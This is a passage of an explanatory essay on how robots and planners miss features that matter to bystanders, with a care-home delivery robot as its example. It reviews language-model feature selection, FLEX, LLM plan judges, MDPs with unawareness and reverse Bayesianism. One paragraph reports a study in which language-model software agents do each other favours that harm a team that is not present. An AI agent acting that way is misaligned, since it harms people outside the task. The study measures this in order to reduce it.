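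The slack has a similar bias. The car first finds the fastest journey, then reduces splashing as much as it can within the allowed delay. If the passenger allows no delay, the method protects pedestrians only when doing so adds no time. This may be acceptable if the passenger is considerate, but the pedestrians have no say in how much delay is allowed.

The survey questions were mainly about harm to the respondents themselves, so the answers can't show how considerate people would be to others. About 77% would tolerate the household robot's side effects, such as water sprayed on a wall while it cleaned the floor. For the self-driving car, nearly 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, and 57% would tolerate hard braking. In each case, the person who put up with the side effect also benefited from the machine. Respondents might have answered quite differently if the robot had sprayed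 a neighbour's wall.

Environment shaping can also burden people who had no part in the decision. Automatic closers let the residents sleep, but a frail resident may struggle to open a heavier door. The manager would miss this if she counted only the price of the closers.

The obvious remedy is to ask the people affected, but in the care home they are asleep when the robot decides. A resident could complain at breakfast, but Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their methods rely on immediate help from people, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. An engineer would also have to match the complaint to a trip in the robot's log.

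An automatic check can sometimes stand in for absent people. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies software agents, run by language models, that do each other favours which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly by making them less helpful. Automatic tests that reported errors caused by earlier edits also reduced harmful favours. The rate was 43.9% without this feedback, 25.5% when the feedback listed the changed files, and 20.7% when it identified the code responsible. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% and 87%, respectively.

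A microphone outside the bedrooms could do the same job for the residents by reporting any trip loud enough to wake them. It would work through the night without waking anyone to ask a question. But just as the tests protected the absent team only from errors the tests could detect, the microphone would protect the residents only from noise. It would not detect the robot's headlights shining under the doors, even if the light woke the residents.

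## Using language models to name missing features

A language model might have identified the robot's headlights as a concern for the care home, as well as the noise of its wheels. People have written a great deal about care homes, night shifts and light sleepers, and a model trained on that text has learned which considerations tend to come up together. The planner's domain file contains none of this information, and neither does a reference domain that leaves out the same things.

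Most of the methods described so far can only weigh features that somebody has already listed. A language model can propose new ones, but they are only useful if the robot has some way of using them.

### Choosing what the robot sees

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method that uses a language model to choose the features for a robot that learns by imitating demonstrations.

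1. Software finds the objects in a camera image and describes each one in words.
2. The language model receives the task and answers yes or no to whether each type of object, and each colour, is relevant.
3. An image editor sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero. The robot learns from the edited images.

If the task is to pick up something that can hold water, the language model might keep pans, bowls and containers of any colour. In a simulation with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than robots trained by ordinary imitation. They performed about as well as robots whose features people had chosen. The 18 people in the study spent significantly less time correcting the language model's list than writing their own.

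This method has the same weakness as task scoping, because what it keeps depends on the stated task. For "take the parcel to the nurses' desk", the language model would probably keep the parcel and the desk and blank out the bedroom doors. The doors were in the camera image, so removing them would turn an underspecified feature into an unmodelled one. More recent systems carry the same risk. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a reward function to ignore whatever a language model labels irrelevant. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the goal to filter out "task irrelevant details" as a language model extracts the state.

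A more cautious version gives the robot the original image as well as the edited one. Peng and colleagues found that both versions performed better than ordinary imitation in tests with new colours and extra objects. An engineer may therefore be able to keep the doors in view without losing much of the benefit.

### Guessing why someone behaved differently

A person's behaviour can reveal that the language model has left something out. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) showed a four-legged robot how to "throw away the can". They guided it straight to the bin when a shirt was on the floor, but took a detour when the object was a drill. The instruction mentions neither object, so the original method could blank out both. The two scenes would then look the same to the robot, even though the person had treated them differently.

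The newer method looks for pairs of demonstrations that meet two conditions:

distance between the demonstrations > κ, and abstraction of scene 1 = abstraction of scene 2

where κ is a threshold. This is close to the expressibility test, with a person's behaviour in place of a verdict. When a pair meets both conditions, the language model receives a list of what the scenes have in common and a list of how they differ. It then suggests preferences that could explain the change in behaviour and gives each a score, with the scores adding up to 1. For the drill, a likely suggestion is "avoid electronics". The method adds the highest-scoring preference to the question about which features are relevant. After demonstrations with only a drill and a shirt, the robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers.

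If no suggestion stands out, the robot asks the person. It measures how spread out the scores are by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, while four equal scores have an entropy of 1.39. The researchers set the threshold at 1, so the robot would act on its best guess in the first case and ask in the second.

In simulation, the method tended to do better than the original when the instruction left out a widely shared preference, such as avoiding hot objects, but the improvement was significant in only four of nine scenarios. Asking helped with personal preferences, such as a favourite food. In a study with 12 people, robots that could ask did significantly better than robots using the original method. Participants also found describing a preference much less frustrating than editing a list of features.

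The night nurse's routes might set off the same process. She takes the corridor at noon and the passage at 3 a.m., and the planning model has no feature that differs between the two trips. But the robot's camera might show dimmed lights and closed bedroom doors at night. Given those differences, a language model could suggest that she is protecting the residents' sleep or keeping the corridor clear for the medicine trolley. If it gave the two explanations similar scores, the robot should ask her. But the entropy of two equal scores is 0.69, so with a threshold of 1 the robot would pick one explanation and continue without asking.

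### Three edits after a correction

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that changes the features in a robot's model when somebody complains. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee across a table that holds a laptop, a phone and a wooden bowl. Its model includes the distance to the bowl, which doesn't matter to the user. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

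1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. They don't, so it proposes the distance to the laptop and writes code to calculate it.
2. **Generalise.** The language model works out the purpose of the complaint, which is to protect electronic devices from spills. The scene description lists the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. FLEX replaces the distance to the laptop with the distance to electronic objects.
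3. **Mask.** The language model considers each feature in turn and answers 1 if the robot needs it and 0 if it doesn't. The bowl gets a 0, so FLEX deletes it.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature.

General knowledge matters most in the second step. The laptop and the phone are both metal, so "keep away from metal objects" would protect them as well as "keep away from electronic objects" on this table, but it would also send the robot on needless detours around cutlery. A language model can choose "electronic" because its training text describes how coffee damages laptops.

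The model may still choose the wrong level of generality. *GIFT* (2026), which describes a related method for inferring the intent behind demonstrations, warns that language models may vary this level unpredictably. One model might turn the complaint into a rule about laptops, and another into a rule about everything expensive.

### How often the edits are right

The researchers tested FLEX in simple grid worlds, one of them a kitchen with a hot stove, a hot kettle and a harmless fridge. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot's starting features determined which edits it needed. The table shows the average reward, scaled so that the best possible route scores 1 and the worst scores 0. All four methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

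| Edits needed | Add features only | Start with a long list and delete | Ask for a whole new list | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

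The add-only method comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024). Unsurprisingly, it did badly in scenarios built to need other edits. The method in the fourth column is a fairer comparison because it could make any change. It never beat FLEX, which suggests that asking about one kind of edit at a time helps.

The researchers also ran each step separately on 105 trials and counted an error whenever the result differed from the expected edit. Adding was wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If the errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. These rates combine missed edits, unnecessary edits and edits that produced the wrong feature, so they don't measure how often the language model overlooked something that mattered.

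Further simulations used a seven-jointed arm that carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task involved five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the right preference after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the delete-only method only on understanding their intent. When the researchers combined these people's corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the right preferences by the end of each sequence.

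### Deleting a feature that someone else needs

Masking removes features that could mislead the robot. If the bowl happened to be near the laptop in every demonstration, the robot might learn to avoid bowls. But the language model selects relevant features based on one user's instruction and corrections, so it may remove a feature that other people depend on.

Suppose the care-home robot has a feature for its distance from the bedroom doors, and a porter tells it, "Don't bump into the linen trolley!" The language model might keep a feature for the trolley and delete the one for the doors. FLEX gives the model the history of corrections, so an earlier complaint from the night nurse would give it a reason to keep the door feature. That protection fails if the nurse and the porter have separate histories, or if an engineer included the door feature from the start and nobody had to complain.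 Each FLEX experiment involved one preference at a time, so none tested what happens when users have different concerns.

An engineer could reduce this risk by recording who asked for each feature and requiring that person's agreement before deleting it. The robot could also keep the feature but ignore it for the porter's deliveries, so that a mistake would be easy to reverse.

### Judging a plan without seeing the model

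A language model can also look for problems in a finished plan before a robot carries it out. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a PDDL domain and problem from an ordinary description, runs a planner and submits the plan to a judge, which is a language model with a separate prompt. The judge receives the original description, the plan, and the names and parameters of the actions, but not the PDDL.

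Hiding the PDDL matters because a plan can be valid in a model that leaves something out. If the judge could read the care-home domain, it would find that every step of the corridor route meets its preconditions and that the robot reaches the desk, so it would have good reason to approve the plan. Without the domain, it has to consider what happens when a robot rolls past bedrooms. Laule and colleagues similarly wanted the judge to assess whether the actions made sense, without being distracted by how the agent had written the PDDL.

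In one of their puzzles, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The agent often wrote domains that let the arm take a ring from underneath another. The description doesn't mention that this is impossible, but the judge can catch the error from general knowledge and tell the agent to correct the PDDL.

The table shows how many problems the system solved with different parts removed, using the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

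| Version | Elevator (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellite (36) | Total (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 |
| Judge sees the planner's original plan | 18 | 14 | 27 | 28 | 87 |
| No judge | 18 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 73 |
| No feedback tools | 19 | 12 | 11 | 26 | 68 |

Removing the judge hurt performance most on the ring puzzle. The system solved two more Hanoi problems without the judge, perhaps because the judge had produced false objections. Each version ran only once, though, so the difference could be chance. Including the judge roughly doubled the text the system generated.

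No version showed the judge the PDDL, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of hiding it. The closest test is the second row, where the judge saw the original plan and the system solved eight fewer problems. In the full system, a language model first simplifies the plan, so that "move from A to B" becomes "move to B". The original plan reveals more about how the agent wrote the domain, which may explain the drop, but the drop could also be because the original plan is harder to follow.

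How well the judge works depends on the language model behind it. With Gemma 4 31b, 29% of problems ended in a plan that didn't work, compared with 8% for DeepSeek, and Laule and colleagues report that Gemma often failed to point out faults. In each experiment, the same model wrote the PDDL and judged the plans, so it might overlook the same things when judging as it did when writing.

These tests counted a plan as successful if every action was possible and the plan reached its goal, so the corridor route at 3 a.m. would pass. No one has tested whether a judge would object on the residents' behalf, and a judge could hardly do so unless the description mentioned the bedrooms and the time.

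### From a name to a working feature

Suppose the judge does object, or the nurse tells FLEX, "Don't wake the residents!" Even if the language model interprets the objection correctly, FLEX can add only features that its code can calculate from the robot's position and the objects and properties in the scene description. If that description doesn't include the time or who is asleep, the closest available feature is probably the distance to the bedroom doors. A rule based on that distance would keep the robot out of the corridor all day, which is the conservative constraint the manager already had.

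Perception can also be an obstacle. In both of Peng and colleagues' studies, most of the four-legged robot's failures happened because the software detected an object but couldn't describe it well, so the language model had no useful description to judge.

Planning also requires predicting how actions change a feature. This is easy for the distance to a laptop, because the laptop stays still and the robot can track its own movements. For sleep, someone has to estimate how likely each trip is to wake a resident. Suppose a night trip along the corridor has a 20% chance of waking someone, and the manager considers one waking as bad as 20 minutes of delay. The expected harm is then equivalent to 4 minutes of delay, so the robot should take the 2-minute detour. If a language model estimates the chance at 1%, the expected harm falls to 0.2 minutes, and the robot takes the corridor. It then wakes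 a resident on about one night trip in five, even though its model includes sleep.

### Common concerns, private ones and unnoticed faults

Language models are most useful for concerns that many people share and write about. According to its paper, FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Peng and colleagues add that text from the internet doesn't represent the preferences of people around the world. If the makers of the robot vacuum had asked a language model about South Korea, they could probably have learned that many people there sleep on the floor, but they couldn't have learned that one resident sleeps every afternoon after dialysis.

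The entropy check offers some protection, since the language model's scores were more spread out for personal preferences than for common ones. But it won't catch a mistake when the scores are concentrated on the wrong preference. For example, if a resident enjoys seeing the robot go by, the model may still score her wanting it to stay away far above the alternatives.

FLEX also depends on someone noticing a fault, and good behaviour can hide one. In one test, a phone lay beside the laptop, so a robot that avoided the laptop avoided the phone as well. The robot's features didn't cover the phone, but the user would see the problem only when someone moved the laptop. People in the care home at 3 a.m. would not have the help that the researchers gave participants in the user study, who were shown the correct movement next to the robot's own.

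The manager could ask a language model for possible concerns before the robot's first delivery instead of waiting for a complaint. Unnecessary suggestions would enlarge the planning model, since ten more yes-or-no features would expand it from 80 states to 81,920. Task scoping could remove features that no delivery affects, and the manager could cross out others.

To measure how well a language model names missing features, a tester could remove 10 features from an expert's planning model and ask the language model what is missing. If it made 25 suggestions and 6 matched removed features, it would have missed 40% of the removed features, and the other 19 suggestions would count as spurious. Somebody would still need to read those 19, because the expert may have left something out too.

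## Agents that can learn of variables they did not know existed

A language model can suggest features to whoever maintains a planning model. Some researchers have instead designed agents that start with an incomplete model and extend it as they work. These agents may not know that a relevant variable exists, which is different from being uncertain about its value.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

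Suppose the care-home robot's model includes the variable residents-asleep, but the robot can't see into the bedrooms. It can assign a 70% probability to the residents being asleep and lower that probability when its microphone picks up a television. This is uncertainty about a known variable. The original robot, whose model lacks the variable, is unaware of it and can't assign any probability, even zero, to the residents being asleep.

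A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among a fixed list of states. None of the 80 states in the earlier care-home model mentions sleep, so none of that total can go to it. Learning from evidence can't add the missing states. Under Bayes' rule, evidence rules out some states and raises the probabilities of others, and Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that this process can only shrink the set of possibilities. Even a listed state stays at zero if it starts there, because the rule multiplies its old probability by a number that depends on the evidence.

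### Searching for unknown actions

The robot's model also lacks actions, such as waiting until morning or closing a bedroom door. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies a decision-maker who knows that her model may lack useful actions. She has a special action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. For a robot, exploring could mean testing random combinations of joint movements.

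The central quantity is D(j, t), the probability that attempt t succeeds when j actions remain to be found in a state and all earlier attempts there have failed. This probability can rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has less surface left to check after each try. It can also fall, as when a mathematician searching for a proof begins to doubt that one exists. It stays constant if every attempt tests a random movement from a fixed set.

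Halpern and colleagues prove that the decision-maker can learn to act nearly optimally if

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if this sum is finite, no attempt is certain to succeed, and a missing action could earn more than the known ones. The sum matters because the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × …, which shrinks to zero only if the sum is infinite. The table shows how much the result depends on how fast D falls.

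| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 5% every time | 90 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99 |
| 1 − log(t + 1)/log(t + 2) | About 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | No number is enough, since the chance never reaches 50% |

The last row is an example from the paper. The result holds even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would earn.

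The paper's algorithm, URMAX, initially treats every action it has rarely tried as if it earned the highest possible reward, so it tries them all. It also explores in each state until the sum of the D values reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 80 states, δ = 5% and a constant 5% chance of discovery, that means 176 attempts in each state, or 14,080 in total. The algorithm needs D as an input, so someone has to estimate how hard it is to find an action that nobody has thought of.

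Unknown states are easier to handle in this framework, because a known action can lead to a new state, which the agent then adds to its model. But this works only if the agent can distinguish the new state from those already in its model. When the robot enters the corridor at 3 a.m., its model records the same state as at noon, so the robot adds nothing.

### Advice that conflicts

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) deals with missing variables as well as missing actions. The agent learns from an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes mistakes. She gives advice only if some time has passed since she last did so, the agent has been doing badly or taking too long, and a better action was available. She then says that one action would have been better than another in the last step.

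The person advising the agent doesn't describe the situation, because a full description might include dozens of variables that the agent lacks. The agent therefore interprets "the last step" using its own description of the state. Suppose the care-home robot takes the passage at noon, and the nurse says the corridor would have been better. At 3 a.m. it takes the corridor, and she says the passage would have been better. She is right both times, but the two situations are identical in the robot's model, so her advice seems contradictory.

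When it finds the conflict, the agent asks the expert which variable had different values at the two times. The expert names one, such as residents-asleep, and the agent adds it to its model. By contrast, the robot that learned penalties from feedback averaged over such conflicts.

The agent also asks a question if it receives different rewards in states that its model describes identically. No reward function over its variables can fit those rewards, so it asks for another variable that affects the reward.

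The expert's answer only has to name something that differed. If she said that the lunch trolley was out at noon, the robot might need another conflict before it learned about the residents. The method also assumes that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it learns that the variable exists. To observe sleep, the robot would need a suitable sensor.

### Reusing old experience

By the time the robot learns about sleep, it may have logged thousands of trips without recording who was asleep. It could estimate the missing values, but it would have to process the whole log repeatedly. It could instead test models that include sleep only on new trips and the others on every trip, but the usual scoring methods tend to favour models tested on less data.

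Innes and Lascarides discard the old data and keep the conclusions drawn from it. The agent has probabilities for which variables affect each feature. When it discovers a new variable Z, it splits each of these probabilities in two:

probability that the same variables matter, without Z = (1 − ρ) × old probability

probability that the same variables matter, along with Z = ρ × old probability

In the experiments, ρ is 0.1. Suppose the robot assigns 80% probability to its battery level after a step depending on position alone, and 20% to it depending on position and the parcel. After the robot learns about sleep, these fall to 72% and 18%, and it assigns 8% to position and sleep and 2% to all three.

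When the agent learns of a new variable, it doesn't change its estimates of how good each state is. In effect, it assumes that the variable makes no difference to future reward until experience shows otherwise. The care-home robot could therefore learn that residents sleep and still rate the corridor as the better route that night.

### Results on small and large problems

Innes and Lascarides tested the agent in two simulations. In the first, a robot fetches coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. It starts out aware of only one of the six variables (whether the user has coffee) and one of the four actions (moving). In the second, an agent in a factory shapes, paints and joins two parts. It starts out aware of only one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. The factory problem has 774,144 combinations of state and action, or about 55,000 states, although the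 paper elsewhere refers to around a million. Rong's earlier application of MDPs with unawareness to robot motion, in 2016, had about 1,000 states.

The agent learned near-optimal behaviour on both problems faster than a version that restarted learning after every discovery. How much it discovered depended on the expert's tolerance for mistakes. With a very tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. It was already doing well enough for the expert to stay silent, and the umbrella would have added only a little reward.

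### Variables that matter only to bystanders

Both methods learn to earn more reward, so they may never discover a variable that matters only to other people. If the care-home reward counts only minutes, the corridor is always the best route. An expert who judged the robot by that reward would never object to that route, and no trip would earn an unexpected amount. Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent eventually performs within the expert's tolerance, but the proof assumes that every variable changes the best action in at least one situation, and residents-asleep would not do so under this reward.

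Including sleep in the reward may not be enough either. In an earlier example, the robot lost 1 point for each minute and 2.5 for waking someone, so at night the corridor was half a point worse than the passage. If the robot takes the corridor on the 5 of its 20 daily trips that are at night, and otherwise behaves perfectly, its average loss is 0.125 points per trip. An expert who tolerates an average loss of 0.2 points would say nothing, so the robot would wake residents five times a night and never learn that they sleep.

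### Splitting states with features the robot already senses

A robot's sensors often record more than its planner uses. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues divide features into active ones, which the planner uses, and inactive ones, which are available to the robot but not in its planning model. Activating a feature splits existing states, so "closed door" might become "closed light door" and "closed heavy door".

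The planning model grows in much the same way when Innes and Lascarides's agent adds a variable as when a robot starts using an inactive feature. But the inactive feature may already be in the robot's log, so the robot can sort its old experience by that feature. The robot also doesn't need anyone to tell it what the feature is.

The robot can leave an action to a person, ask for approval, act under supervision or act alone. It learns to predict how the person will respond at each level of autonomy, and uses these predictions to decide how much help to ask for. When its predictions are poor, it tries to refine its model.

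1. It finds a state and action for which it can't confidently predict the person's response, despite having enough examples.
2. It selects the inactive features that seem most useful for predicting the responses.
3. It trains a new predictor with each candidate feature and tests it on data held back from training.
4. If the best candidate improves the predictions enough, the robot adds it to the planning model.

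Suppose the care-home robot has asked to use the corridor 20 times. The nurse approved all 15 requests during the day and refused all 5 at night. If the robot's model omits the time of day, it can predict only a 75% chance of approval for each request. But its log contains the time of each request, and separating day from night accounts for every answer. A robot that finds this pattern itself automates what the engineer did earlier with the nurse's overrides.

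The researchers tested the method on a simulated campus delivery robot that had to deal with doors and road crossings. Its model initially included only traffic at the crossings and whether each door was open. Over 200 deliveries, the robot found all four missing features: the size of the doors, how they opened, visibility at the crossings and the time of day. It did so even though irrelevant features, such as door colour, sometimes matched relevant ones. The time of day mattered because it indicated how many pedestrians were about, which the robot couldn't sense. It could similarly indicate whether people are asleep.

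The robot needs varied experience to find such features. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which a robot that always made the same delivery used only one crossing and never discovered what its model of crossings lacked. A feature that matters in only a few states can also fail the test in step 4. If the nurse objected only when the robot passed one light sleeper's door, the overall improvement in prediction might be too small to pass.

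This method predicts a person's approval, so it can detect a concern for bystanders as long as that person objects on their behalf. But Basich and colleagues' guarantee that it will resolve every unpredictable state holds only if the robot has access to all the features behind the person's responses. Otherwise, consistent answers can keep looking random. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems (2020)* notes that the robot may then settle for a low level of autonomy. In the care home, it might keep asking before it uses the corridor, which would annoy the nurse but let the residents sleep.

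### How beliefs should change

Decision theorists have also studied how a person's beliefs should change when she becomes aware of something new. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a state specifies the result each available act would have. With two routes and two possible results, on time or late, there are 2² = 4 states. If the manager discovers a third result, such as a frightened resident blocking the robot's way, there are 3² = 9, which adds five states to the original four. If she instead discovers a third act, such as waiting until morning, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two.

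In both cases, the theory requires the relative probabilities of the old possibilities to stay the same:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If A has split into multiple states, the new P(A) is their total probability. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism", because the set of possibilities grows instead of shrinking. They derive it from assumptions about choice, including that discovering a new result doesn't change preferences between options that differ only in the old states.

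Suppose the manager thinks a trip along the corridor has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late. She then realises a resident might block the robot completely, and gives this a probability of 20%. The other probabilities become 72% and 8%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. Innes and Lascarides's rule for old data also keeps the ratio the same, since 72% and 18% have the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

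One objection is that a discovery can bear more on some old possibilities than on others. Suppose a resident is tired one morning, and the manager thinks noise and illness are equally likely causes. The only noise she has thought of is traffic. When she becomes aware that the robot passes the bedrooms at night, she will reasonably think noise more likely than illness, which changes the ratio between their probabilities. Stefánsson, summarising joint work with Katie Steele, argues that the rule isn't suitable in general and proposes a more restricted one.

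A defender could reply that by "noise" the manager had meant traffic, and that traffic and illness can still be equally likely. If she now gives traffic, illness and the robot a third each, the rule holds for traffic and illness but not for noise as a whole. Whether she has broken the rule therefore depends on which of her new beliefs corresponds to the old one. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples from Mahtani by separating the change in a person's set of possibilities from the change in her probabilities. He argues that a theory has to explain the first before it can prescribe the second.

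Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine the probability of the new outcome, so the manager could have chosen 1% or 60% instead of 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. Their theory also doesn't determine how good or bad the new outcome is, because it fixes only the values of outcomes she already knew about. A manager who has just learned that the robot can wake people needs both numbers to choose a route.

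### Acting on a suspicion

Sometimes there are signs that a model is missing a feature before anyone can name it. No weighting of the known features may fit the nurse's choices, or her approvals may look random. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents the suspicion that something is missing by adding an outcome called "none of the above", with its own probability and value.

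In one example, two medicines can each succeed or fail. One is established and the other is new and more effective in tests, but either might have unforeseen long-term side effects. Adding "none of the above" as a third possible result for each medicine gives nine states, only four of which can be fully described. A person who fears the unknown assigns "none of the above" a low value and acts more cautiously when she thinks it more likely. Discoveries can reduce people's sense of ignorance, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or increase it, as when the structure of DNA raised new questions.

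A suspicion affects the choice between two actions only if it applies more to one than to the other. If an unnamed harm is equally likely in the corridor and the passage, it makes both routes worse by the same amount, and the robot takes the corridor because it is faster. Suppose instead that the robot infers from the nurse's unexplained objections that the chance of harm is 5% in the corridor and 1% in the passage. The passage takes 2 minutes longer but lowers the chance of harm by 4 percentage points, so it is better if the harm is worse than 50 minutes of delay (2 / 0.04 = 50).

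The robot should therefore start by finding out which actions get unpredictable responses. It can then search its log for an unused feature that explains them, and if that fails, ask the nurse what was different. It should not try random actions near the bedrooms, because an action with unknown effects could cause the harm the robot is trying to identify. In the meantime, it can take the passage on every trip and, if the passage is closed, ask before using the corridor.

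In a later paper on these systems, Basich describes a rule that the robot must get a person's permission before it tries any new level of autonomy. For example, a self-driving car might learn that its driver rarely intervenes when it overtakes on clear days with little traffic, and ask to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the robot starts with only acceptable levels of autonomy, it never goes beyond what the person would allow.

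But each permission applies to a state as the robot's model describes it. If the nurse lets the robot use the corridor unsupervised at noon, a robot whose model omits the time of day will apply that permission at 3 a.m. too. The engineer could avoid this by storing each permission with everything the robot's sensors recorded at the time, including the hour and the light level. The robot would then ask again whenever its readings were unlike any that the nurse had approved. It would ask some unnecessary questions, perhaps on the first cloudy afternoon, but it would also ask before its first trip past the bedrooms in the dark.
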